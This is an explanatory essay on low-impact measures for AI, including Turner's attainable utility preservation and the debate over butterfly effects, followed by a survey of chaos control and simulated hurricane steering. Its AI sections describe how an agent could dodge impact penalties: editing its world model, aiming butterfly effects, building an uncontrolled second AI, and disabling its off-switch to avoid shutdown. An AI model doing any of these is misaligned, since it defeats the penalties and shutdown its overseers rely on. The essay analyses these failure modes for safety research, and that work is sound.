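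They also consider whether an impact is low if nobody could detect it later. If no trace remains of someone who lived in nineteenth-century London, that person probably had little impact. But an ideal observer with complete information might always find a trace, much as the baker's map never erases a digit. They therefore propose revealing randomly chosen facts about the future to an observer and measuring how many the observer needs before the evidence is about ten times as probable on one hypothesis as on the other.

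This measure works well for the devices on the island. If the facts are the landing places of storms, a single landing in cell 7 is 1,024 times as probable with the steering device as without it, so one landing is enough to detect the device. The paddle would go undetected however many landing places were recorded. The measure would also detect a volcano that funneled every storm into one cell, as an impact measure should.

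According to *Low-impact agency*, if a penalty is based on the AI's predictions, the AI could also lower it by changing its model of the world until it no longer predicted the damage. A coarse description doesn't guarantee a sensible score either. The review gives the example of an AI that slightly unbalances the Earth and calculates that this will move the planets substantially within a billion years. If impact is measured by the mass displaced, killing everyone on Earth would add almost nothing to it.

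### The breakfast that swings an election

Armstrong and Levinstein give an example of a large effect that they think should count as low impact. On election day, an AI makes breakfast for a capricious voter. Partly because the breakfast is apricots rather than biscuits, the voter chooses Alice over Bob, and Alice wins. They argue that an election this close could have been decided by many trivial things, so the measure should count only effects that someone could have predicted.

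In Filan's version of the case, the voter would eat apricots and elect Alice without the AI. The voter prefers biscuits, but would elect Bob after eating them. Filan takes Armstrong and Levinstein to favor serving biscuits, while most impact measures would lead the AI to serve apricots. Filan isn't sure that biscuits are the right answer, because an AI that could decide many closely balanced outcomes might put too much pressure on important features of the world.

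A variant suggested by Armstrong replaces the biscuits with a "mega-breakfast", better than any existing breakfast, that only this AI can make. Making this breakfast also changes who wins the election. Filan's instinct is that the AI should make a normal breakfast in this case, and that this favors choosing apricots in the original one.

The two sides are partly judging different cases. If nobody can predict how the voter will react, both breakfasts leave Alice and Bob with the same chances, and the AI might as well serve the one the voter prefers. But if the AI knows that biscuits will elect Bob, it can choose the winner. One such choice would be hard to distinguish from luck. If the AI decided 20 evenly balanced elections in favor of the same party, the default probability of that result would be about one in a million, or 20 bits on Yudkowsky's score. Yet if each breakfast counted as low-impact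 because the election was close, all 20 would, so closeness is a poor reason for calling the impact low and unpredictability is a better one.

### The debate in 2019

In April 2019 the AI researcher Alexander Turner asked why other researchers were pessimistic about impact measures. In a reply collected in *Best reasons for pessimism about impact of impact measures*, Filan argued that turning on any computer that does important work changes the world enormously, from the weather to which children are born. Filan concluded that an impact measure would have to describe the world in nearly the same terms people use to judge how good it is. Teaching an AI those terms might take as much human help as teaching it human values directly, which would make the impact measure unnecessary. Filan called this an impression more than a belief.

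Victoria Krakovna, who had designed an impact measure, doubted that describing the world in better terms would be enough. People's ordinary descriptions also distinguish a world where one child is born from a world where a different child is born. People aren't blamed for changing who is born by taking a different route to work, because they can't predict that effect. Krakovna therefore thought that a designer would have to separate butterfly effects from other effects, or measure impact with a model of the world too weak to predict them.

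Both options leave a loophole. Krakovna pointed out that an AI, unlike a person, might be able to cause butterfly effects on purpose. If the penalty ignored such effects, the AI could use them to change the world without being penalized. Limiting the AI's ability to predict the results of its actions would close the loophole but make the AI less useful. How serious the loophole is depends on how well any AI could predict a chaotic system. AI Impacts argues that even a small uncertainty about the starting state makes some predictions impossible for any intelligence, although the system's statistics may remain predictable.

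Filan agreed about the loophole and suggested examining an AI's internal workings to see whether it was deliberately optimizing some part of the world it was supposed to leave alone, such as who will be alive in the distant future. From outside, an accidental change in who is born could look exactly the same as a deliberate one. Filan added that such an examination might require a better understanding of what optimization is.

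Krakovna's third concern was that chaos makes every action irreversible, including doing nothing, because the world never returns to exactly the same state. This is a problem for measures, including Krakovna's own, that penalize an AI for losing the ability to return to particular states. Krakovna thought an AI could still preserve its options. For example, breaking a vase makes it harder to satisfy a goal that involves having vases, even if the air molecules end up in different places either way.

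Turner, writing as TurnTrout (2019), argued in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* that researchers had been wrong to ask how different the world is instead of how much the difference matters to someone. Rearranging stars that nobody can ever reach would change the state of the world enormously, but it would not matter to us. On this view, an event has an impact on people when it changes their ability to get what they want.

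### Measuring what the AI could still achieve

*Attainable utility preservation*, Turner's method, applies a related idea to the AI's own abilities. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, give the AI a main task and a set of extra goals that it isn't supposed to pursue. Before each action, the AI calculates how well it could achieve each extra goal if it took the action, and how well it could if it did nothing for one step. The penalty adds up the differences:

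penalty(s, a) = Σ |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

Here, s is the current state, a is the action, and ∅ means doing nothing. Q_i is the average total reward the AI would get on goal i if it acted as well as possible from then on, with later rewards counting for less. The AI divides the penalty by a scaling factor, multiplies it by a chosen weight, and subtracts it from the reward for its main task.

In the storm example, let the extra goals be "the storm lands in cell 1", "the storm lands in cell 2" and so on, each worth 1 point. An AI that doesn't know the exact weather has a 1 in 1,024 chance of achieving each goal whether or not it runs a fan, so the fan's penalty is 0. Suppose the AI then has one opportunity to build a steering device with a dial. Building it raises the AI's chance of achieving each goal from 1/1,024 to 1, so the penalty is 1,023. Because each Q is already an average, the AI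 averages before it subtracts, as in Armstrong's first reading.

The penalty counts gains in ability as well as losses. Turner and colleagues give the example of an AI that expects its operators to shut it down. Avoiding the shutdown would improve its ability to achieve almost any goal, so a measure that counted only losses would not discourage the AI from doing so.

They tested the method in small grid worlds, where an AI had tasks such as reaching a square without getting a crate permanently stuck in a corner. The extra goals were random, and as few as five were enough to produce cautious behavior. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), presents the same result. This result is evidence that abilities to achieve different goals tend to rise and fall together, but the grid worlds aren't chaotic like the weather, so the experiments don't test the method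 against chaos. Krakovna suggested trying impact measures in Atari games as a next step.

Krakovna also worried that in the real world most random goals would be about things like the positions of air molecules. Turner replied that the method could use the AI's observations instead of the full state of the world, and that its one extra goal could be for the AI to stay switched on. Krakovna accepted that the worry doesn't apply to that goal.

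A calculation suggests that random goals may be less of a problem than Krakovna feared. Suppose the AI can predict everything exactly, and a random goal gives each possible future a random score between 0 and 1. If the AI had no further choices after its next action, the scores with and without that action would differ by a third on average. But if it could then choose among 1,000 courses of action, each leading to an unrelated future, the best available score would be about 0.999 in both cases, and the average difference would be only 0.001. Butterfly effects would replace all the possible futures with others but leave the AI almost equally able to achieve its random goals.

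The same calculation shows why Krakovna's loophole remains. This AI could choose whichever of the 1,000 futures best suited its main task, and would incur almost no penalty as long as each step left it with plenty of options. The penalty discourages it from gaining the ability to steer storms, but may not stop it from using an ability it already has.

Comparing only one step at a time also misses delayed effects. In one of the grid worlds, the AI will be shut down unless it disables its off-switch within two steps. If the extra goal is to stay on, and each later step counts for 0.4% less than the one before, disabling the switch is worth 250 points. Doing nothing for one step is worth 249, because the AI could still disable the switch on the next step, so the penalty is 1 when it should be 250. Turner and colleagues fix this by comparing what the AI could achieve after a longer period of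 inaction, with and without the first action.

In a chaotic world, this fix can bring back the original problem. If the period of inaction lasts for weeks, storms will come ashore in that time. An AI that could predict them exactly would find that they landed in different places in the two cases, so any extra goal about those storms would add to the penalty, even if the AI had only run a fan. An AI that knew only the probabilities would not have this problem.

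An AI could also avoid a penalty that measures only its own abilities. *Low-impact agency* describes how an AI could escape penalties for becoming more powerful by building a second AI that it doesn't control. In the storm example, the second AI could steer every storm while the first still couldn't steer any. A measure based on where storms land would detect the change whichever AI caused it.

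## How a small push in a chaotic system can be aimed

The steering device on the island has three things that the paddle lacks: a model that predicts what each puff will do, measurements of the air, and a choice of puffs. The doubling map shows how they work together. Suppose a number starts at 0.2 and would return to 0.2 after 20 steps, but we want it to be 0.7 by then. A push doubles at every step, so we divide the gap of 0.5 by 2^20 and raise the starting number by the result, about 0.00000048.

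The measurement matters as much as the push. If the number really started at 0.2000003, the same push would take it to 0.015, because the measurement error grows as fast as the push, even though it starts smaller.

### Waiting for the right moment

*Controlling Chaos* (Ott, Grebogi and Yorke, 1990) describes a way to control a chaotic system without forecasting it far ahead. The method relies on the many repeating cycles that a chaotic system has, such as 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 in the doubling map. A system that started exactly on a cycle would follow it forever, but the slightest error moves the system away. As the system wanders, it eventually comes close to every cycle.

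The method has five steps:

1. Record the system running freely, and use the record to find some of its short cycles.
2. Choose the cycle that gives the best results, such as the highest output from a chemical reactor.
3. Change one of the system's settings slightly, and measure how far the cycle moves. Also measure how fast nearby states approach the cycle in some directions and leave it in others.
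4. Return the setting to normal and wait until the system happens to come close to the cycle.
5. Adjust the setting by just enough to put the next state on a path that leads toward the cycle. Repeat whenever the system starts to drift away.

Nobody needs to know the system's equations, because a long record of one variable is enough.

Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, illustrate the method with the logistic map, which turns a number x into r·x·(1 − x). At r = 3.8 the map is chaotic, but the number x* = 0.7368 would repeat forever. When x comes close to x*, the controller changes r by

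Δr = r·(2x* − 1)·(x − x*) / [x*·(1 − x*)]

Suppose x is 0.001 too high. Without a correction, it would be 0.0018 too low at the next step, and the error would keep growing. The formula gives an increased r of 3.8093 for that one step, which leaves an error of only 0.000008.

The smaller the allowed change in r, the longer the wait before control can begin. If r can change by at most 0.01, the correction works only when x is within about 0.001 of x*. The map would take roughly 360 steps to get that close if its values were evenly spread over their range. Limiting the change to 0.001 would make the average wait ten times longer. Random noise can also knock a controlled system out of its cycle, and then the wait starts again.

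Ott and colleagues argue that chaos can be an advantage because a chaotic system has many cycles to choose from, and its operator can switch between them without rebuilding the system. In a system that already repeats one stable cycle, a small adjustment changes that cycle only slightly. Ott's 2006 encyclopedia article *Controlling Chaos*, which has the same title as the 1990 paper, lists successful experiments with mechanical systems, lasers, heart tissue and chemical reactions.

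### Getting there quickly

Waiting is impractical when the target is very small. In the doubling map, a number takes a billion steps on average to hit a target one billionth wide by chance. But anyone who knows the starting number precisely enough can hit that target in 20 steps with a push of less than a millionth.

Troy Shinbrot and colleagues developed this idea in *Using chaos to direct trajectories to targets* (1990). They choose a small change to one of the system's settings that will grow and carry the system to the target. The method still works with a little noise or small errors in the model. In one example from *Using chaos to target stationary states of flows* (1992), the system reached its target in about 10 units of time, compared with about 10 billion without control. Kostelich, Grebogi and colleagues (1993) extended the method to a mechanical model in which errors grow in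 two independent directions. The model reached its target in 35 steps, compared with about 100 billion without control.

Those figures come from computer models, but Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) reported the first laboratory demonstration in *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*.

In a much larger example from Ott's article, NASA scientists wanted in 1982 to send a spacecraft to a comet due in 1985. A new one would have been expensive, so they used a probe that was already in space from another mission and had a little fuel left. The combined gravity of the Earth and Moon made the probe's motion chaotic, so small maneuvers could produce large changes in its path. The probe followed a complicated route that took it very close to the Moon and then out to the comet, the first ever visited by a spacecraft. NASA could aim the probe because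 it knew the laws of motion very accurately and had only a few bodies to consider.

### The price in knowledge

To choose the right push, a controller has to predict what would happen without it. If the prediction must be correct to within ε at time t, the starting error can't be larger than ε·e^(−λt), because it will grow by a factor of e^(λt). For a quantity between 0 and 1, the number of binary digits needed is

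bits = log₂(1/ε) + λt/ln 2

The second term is the number of extra bits needed to act early. In the doubling map it grows by one bit per step, so choosing among 1,024 cells 20 steps ahead takes 10 + 20 = 30 bits. A system with several unstable directions has a separate term for each direction, with its own exponent.

For Lorenz's three equations, the Lyapunov exponent λ is about 0.91, so aiming a push one unit of time further ahead requires about 1.3 more bits of precision. The atmosphere has far more unstable directions, and if Lorenz was right about the limits of weather prediction, no finite number of extra bits would be enough to aim a push more than about two weeks ahead.

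In 2000 Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd proved a general limit on feedback, which means choosing each action according to measurements of the system:

ΔH_feedback ≤ ΔH_blind + I(X; C)

Here ΔH_feedback is the number of bits by which feedback reduces uncertainty about the system's state. ΔH_blind is the largest reduction possible without measurements, and I(X; C) is the mutual information between the state X and the control action C. Each bit a controller learns about the system therefore lets it remove at most one bit of uncertainty beyond what blind control could remove.

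On the coast of 1,024 cells, a storm's landing place is uncertain by 10 bits. Running the paddle without looking at the weather does not reduce this uncertainty. The steering device removes all 10 bits, so its puffs must reflect at least 10 bits of information about the weather before each storm.

This is consistent with the 30 bits needed in the doubling map. The first 20 binary digits of the starting number have disappeared by step 20, so the right push depends only on the next ten, which carry the 10 bits that the bound requires. But an ordinary instrument can't read the twenty-first digit unless it is also precise enough to read the first twenty.

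### Keeping Lorenz's model on one wing

A plot of Lorenz's three equations looks like a butterfly, with one wing for each direction the fluid can turn. In *Control simulation experiment with Lorenz's butterfly attractor*, Miyoshi and Sun (2022) tried to keep the system on one wing, so that the fluid would never reverse direction.

The experiment used one run of the equations to represent nature, and the controller had no access to that run's true state. Every eight time steps, the controller received measurements of all three variables, with typical errors of about 1.4. It combined these with its own model to produce three estimates of the state, which reduced the error to about 0.32. It then ran a forecast from each estimate. If any forecast crossed to the other wing, the controller applied a small push to the nature run at each of the next seven steps. It set the direction of the push by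 comparing a forecast that crossed with one that didn't.

A typical push was 0.05, while the uncontrolled system moved by about 0.96 at every step. Miyoshi and Sun made 40 runs for each combination of settings and counted a run as successful only if it stayed on one wing for 8,000 steps, or about 107 trips around the wing.

The success rate depended strongly on how far ahead the controller forecast. It was very low for forecasts shorter than 2.5 trips, probably because the system takes about 2.3 trips on average to change wings. With forecasts of four trips, pushes only slightly larger than 0.04, or about 3% of the typical measurement error, were effective even when the controller could change only y or only z. Pushes of 0.02 were usually too weak.

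Larger pushes didn't always work better. Many pushes were responses to false alarms, when the forecast showed a crossing that would not have happened even without a push. Small pushes did no harm in these cases, but pushes about as large as the system's own movement in one step could make things worse.

A controller can aim a push of 0.05 even when its estimate of the state is wrong by 0.32. Seven such pushes in roughly the same direction add up to 0.35, and new measurements arrive before the next set. Miyoshi and Sun found that even pushes that failed to prevent a crossing helped to make later control possible. The forecasts were also accurate enough to be useful, because an error of 0.32 grows about 15-fold over four trips, to about 5, while the centers of the two wings are 24 apart.

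*Control simulation experiments of extreme events with the Lorenz-96 model* (Sun, Miyoshi and Richard, 2023) used the same approach to prevent extreme events in a larger model, again with incomplete and imperfect measurements. *Ensemble Kalman filter meets model predictive control in chaotic systems* (2024) repeated the original experiment and found that the method worked only when the forecasts were artificially spread out, probably because the controller needs at least one forecast that crosses and one that doesn't.

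These controllers had to estimate the state, but they had advantages that no weather agency has. The 2022 controller used the same equations as the simulated system, could change the variables directly, and in the main experiment measured every one of them.

### Steering simulated storms

People have tried to change real hurricanes. In 1961 an aircraft released silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft then measured weaker winds near the storm's center. But nobody could check whether the winds would have weakened without the silver iodide, and Project Stormfury, a long American research program, never confirmed that the method worked.

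Simulations allow the comparison but can make control look too easy. Sawada, Minamide and colleagues (2025), in *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability*, criticize earlier studies for treating one uncontrolled simulation as the truth even beyond the point where anyone could forecast a real storm, which in effect assumes unlimited predictability.

Sawada and colleagues hid the true state of a simulated tropical cyclone from their controller. Once an hour for three days, the controller used a one-hour forecast to decide where to remove water vapor from the air just above the sea. The most useful places were about 250 kilometers from the center. Removing moisture weakened the thunderstorms around the eye, so the storm released less heat and its winds slowed. The method worked in five of the six versions of the experiment and failed in the one with the smallest interventions.

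The area treated at any one time could be less than 1,000 square kilometers, compared with about 100,000 in an earlier proposal to cool the sea. But the change there was large, equivalent to cutting evaporation by 25% to 50%. The controller also received hourly measurements throughout the storm, at a density no real observing network provides. Sawada and colleagues didn't claim to have shown that real cyclones can be controlled.

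Hakim and Agrawal (2026), in *Gray Swan Factory*, changed the path of Hurricane Fiona in a model of the whole atmosphere. The real storm moved north across the Atlantic in 2022 and came ashore in Nova Scotia. They searched for a small change to the weather two days earlier that would have sent it to the mid-Atlantic coast of the United States, where Hurricane Sandy struck in 2012. They wanted to find plausible disasters for planners to prepare for, not to steer real storms.

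The search used NeuralGCM, a weather model that combines conventional equations with a component learned from data. It ran a forecast and measured how far the pressure at the chosen place was from a very low target. It then adjusted the starting weather by working backward through the model, as Vonich and Hakim had done with GraphCast. A penalty discouraged large changes. After 1,000 rounds, the simulated Fiona turned sharply west and reached the coast with a central pressure of 919 hectopascals, making it more intense than Sandy, whose pressure was 940. The same search produced Sandy-like storms from four other hurricanes.

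Most of the effect came from changes to the weather around Fiona, especially a trough in the jet stream that later merged with the storm. The trough in the altered forecast was close to the coldest on record for the time of year, so the search had found an unlikely situation.

The model's grid points were about 300 kilometers apart, much too far to represent a hurricane's core. Two finer but still fairly coarse versions gave similar results. Hakim and Agrawal don't know how much the coarseness matters, and they recommend testing the altered weather in a detailed conventional model. Their search also doesn't measure how probable the result was.

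Huang, Liu and Lall (2026), in *Weather Jiu-Jitsu*, propose using small, well-timed changes to steer dangerous weather. They tested the idea in Aurora, a machine-learning model of the atmosphere, by applying a single set of changes at two or three places several days before each disaster. They chose places upstream where nearby air flows were separating fastest.

| Simulated event | Effect of the changes |
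|---|---|
| Hurricane Sandy, 2012 | Path moved by about 322 km |
| Texas freeze, 2021 | Coldest departure from normal reduced by about 10°C |
| Band of moist air called an atmospheric river, 2022 | Moisture transport reduced by about 5% |

The changes were sizable, warming the air by 6.7 to 10.4 degrees and altering its moisture by 2.3 to 3.4 grams per kilogram. Heating one cubic kilometer of air near the ground by 10 degrees takes about as much energy as a large power station produces in three hours. Huang and colleagues suggest that cloud seeding could supply the heat by making water vapor condense or freeze, but nobody has shown that it could do so on this scale.

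*Targeted Adaptive Chaos Control of Regimes and Eddy Strength*, by Liu, Huang and Lall, reports that control used less than 2% of the system's total energy, but that figure comes from simple models with three variables. The paper defines energy as the square of a push's size, so a push with 2% of the system's energy is about 14% as large as the system's state.

Moving Sandy by 322 kilometers in a simulation does not by itself show good aim, since the paddle on the island moved its storm by 400 kilometers. A better test would be to repeat the experiment from many slightly different starting states and check whether the storm usually moves the intended way. Huang and colleagues propose such comparisons as future work.

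In the Fiona and Aurora experiments, the researchers knew the simulated starting state exactly and could edit it directly. A real operator would have to estimate the state from incomplete measurements and have a machine that could change it. The calculation could also be an obstacle. *Regime identification and control of extremes in the non-autonomous Lorenz model* (2025) describes it as computationally impractical to solve for the best time, place and size of a push in a full atmospheric model. Hakim and Agrawal's search was practical because it used a fast, coarse model.

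### Prediction and control

Jeffrey Heninger, who wrote about chaos for AI Impacts, argues that chaos limits what any intelligence, however capable, can predict, because no amount of reasoning makes up for missing information about the starting state. Gwern Branwen replied that unstable systems are also the easiest to control, because a small push can have a large effect.

Suppose we want a number under the doubling map to be in a particular one of 1,024 cells after 1,000 steps. To arrange this with one push at the start, we would have to know the starting number to 1,010 binary digits, or about 304 decimal digits, which is far more precise than any physical measurement. But if we can correct the number at every step, we can keep it near the cycle 0.2, 0.4, 0.8, 0.6 until ten steps before the end. A push of less than a thousandth will then grow about a thousandfold, enough to take the number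 to any of the cells. If we keep correcting small errors until the end, we need to measure only about 11 binary digits each time, and no push has to be larger than a thousandth once the number is on the cycle.

A controller can therefore decide where a system will be without predicting far ahead what it would do uncontrolled. Heninger's limit still applies to whatever the controller leaves alone, and to any plan that depends on one early push, such as a single wingbeat a month before a storm.

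Gwern's point holds only if the controller can measure and push faster than errors grow. Sensitivity can also make control harder. When Liu and colleagues started Lorenz's model well inside one wing, they kept it there for 2,000 steps with 201 mostly small pushes. When they started it near the boundary between the wings, where small differences grow very fast, the early pushes had to be more than twice as large, and it was hard to keep the system from switching wings. Boccaletti and colleagues point out that some states can't be controlled by small changes to a given setting, because those changes hardly move the system in the unstable direction.

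Large systems are also harder to control. The successful experiments mostly involved systems that a few numbers can describe, and in 2000 Boccaletti and colleagues still considered the control of patterns spread across space, such as turbulence, an open question. The atmosphere is an extreme case, with unstable motions everywhere and at every scale from storms down to small eddies. The simulations give some reason to think that frequent interventions could influence one storm over hours or days, but much less reason to think that anyone could use a puff of air to choose, weeks ahead, where a storm will land.

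### The same push with and without aim

Hakim and Agrawal also made 1,000 random changes to the temperatures in Fiona's starting weather, with about the same average size as the change their search had found. None of the resulting storms came close to the position of the Sandy-like one, and all were much weaker. Most differed mainly in how far they had traveled along Fiona's normal path. Miyoshi and Sun likewise found that pushes in random directions were ineffective at keeping Lorenz's model on one wing.

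The size of a push therefore can't show whether anything aimed it, and neither can its exact form. By coincidence, the paddle might one day release exactly the puff that the steering device would have released, and the storm would go to the empty bay.
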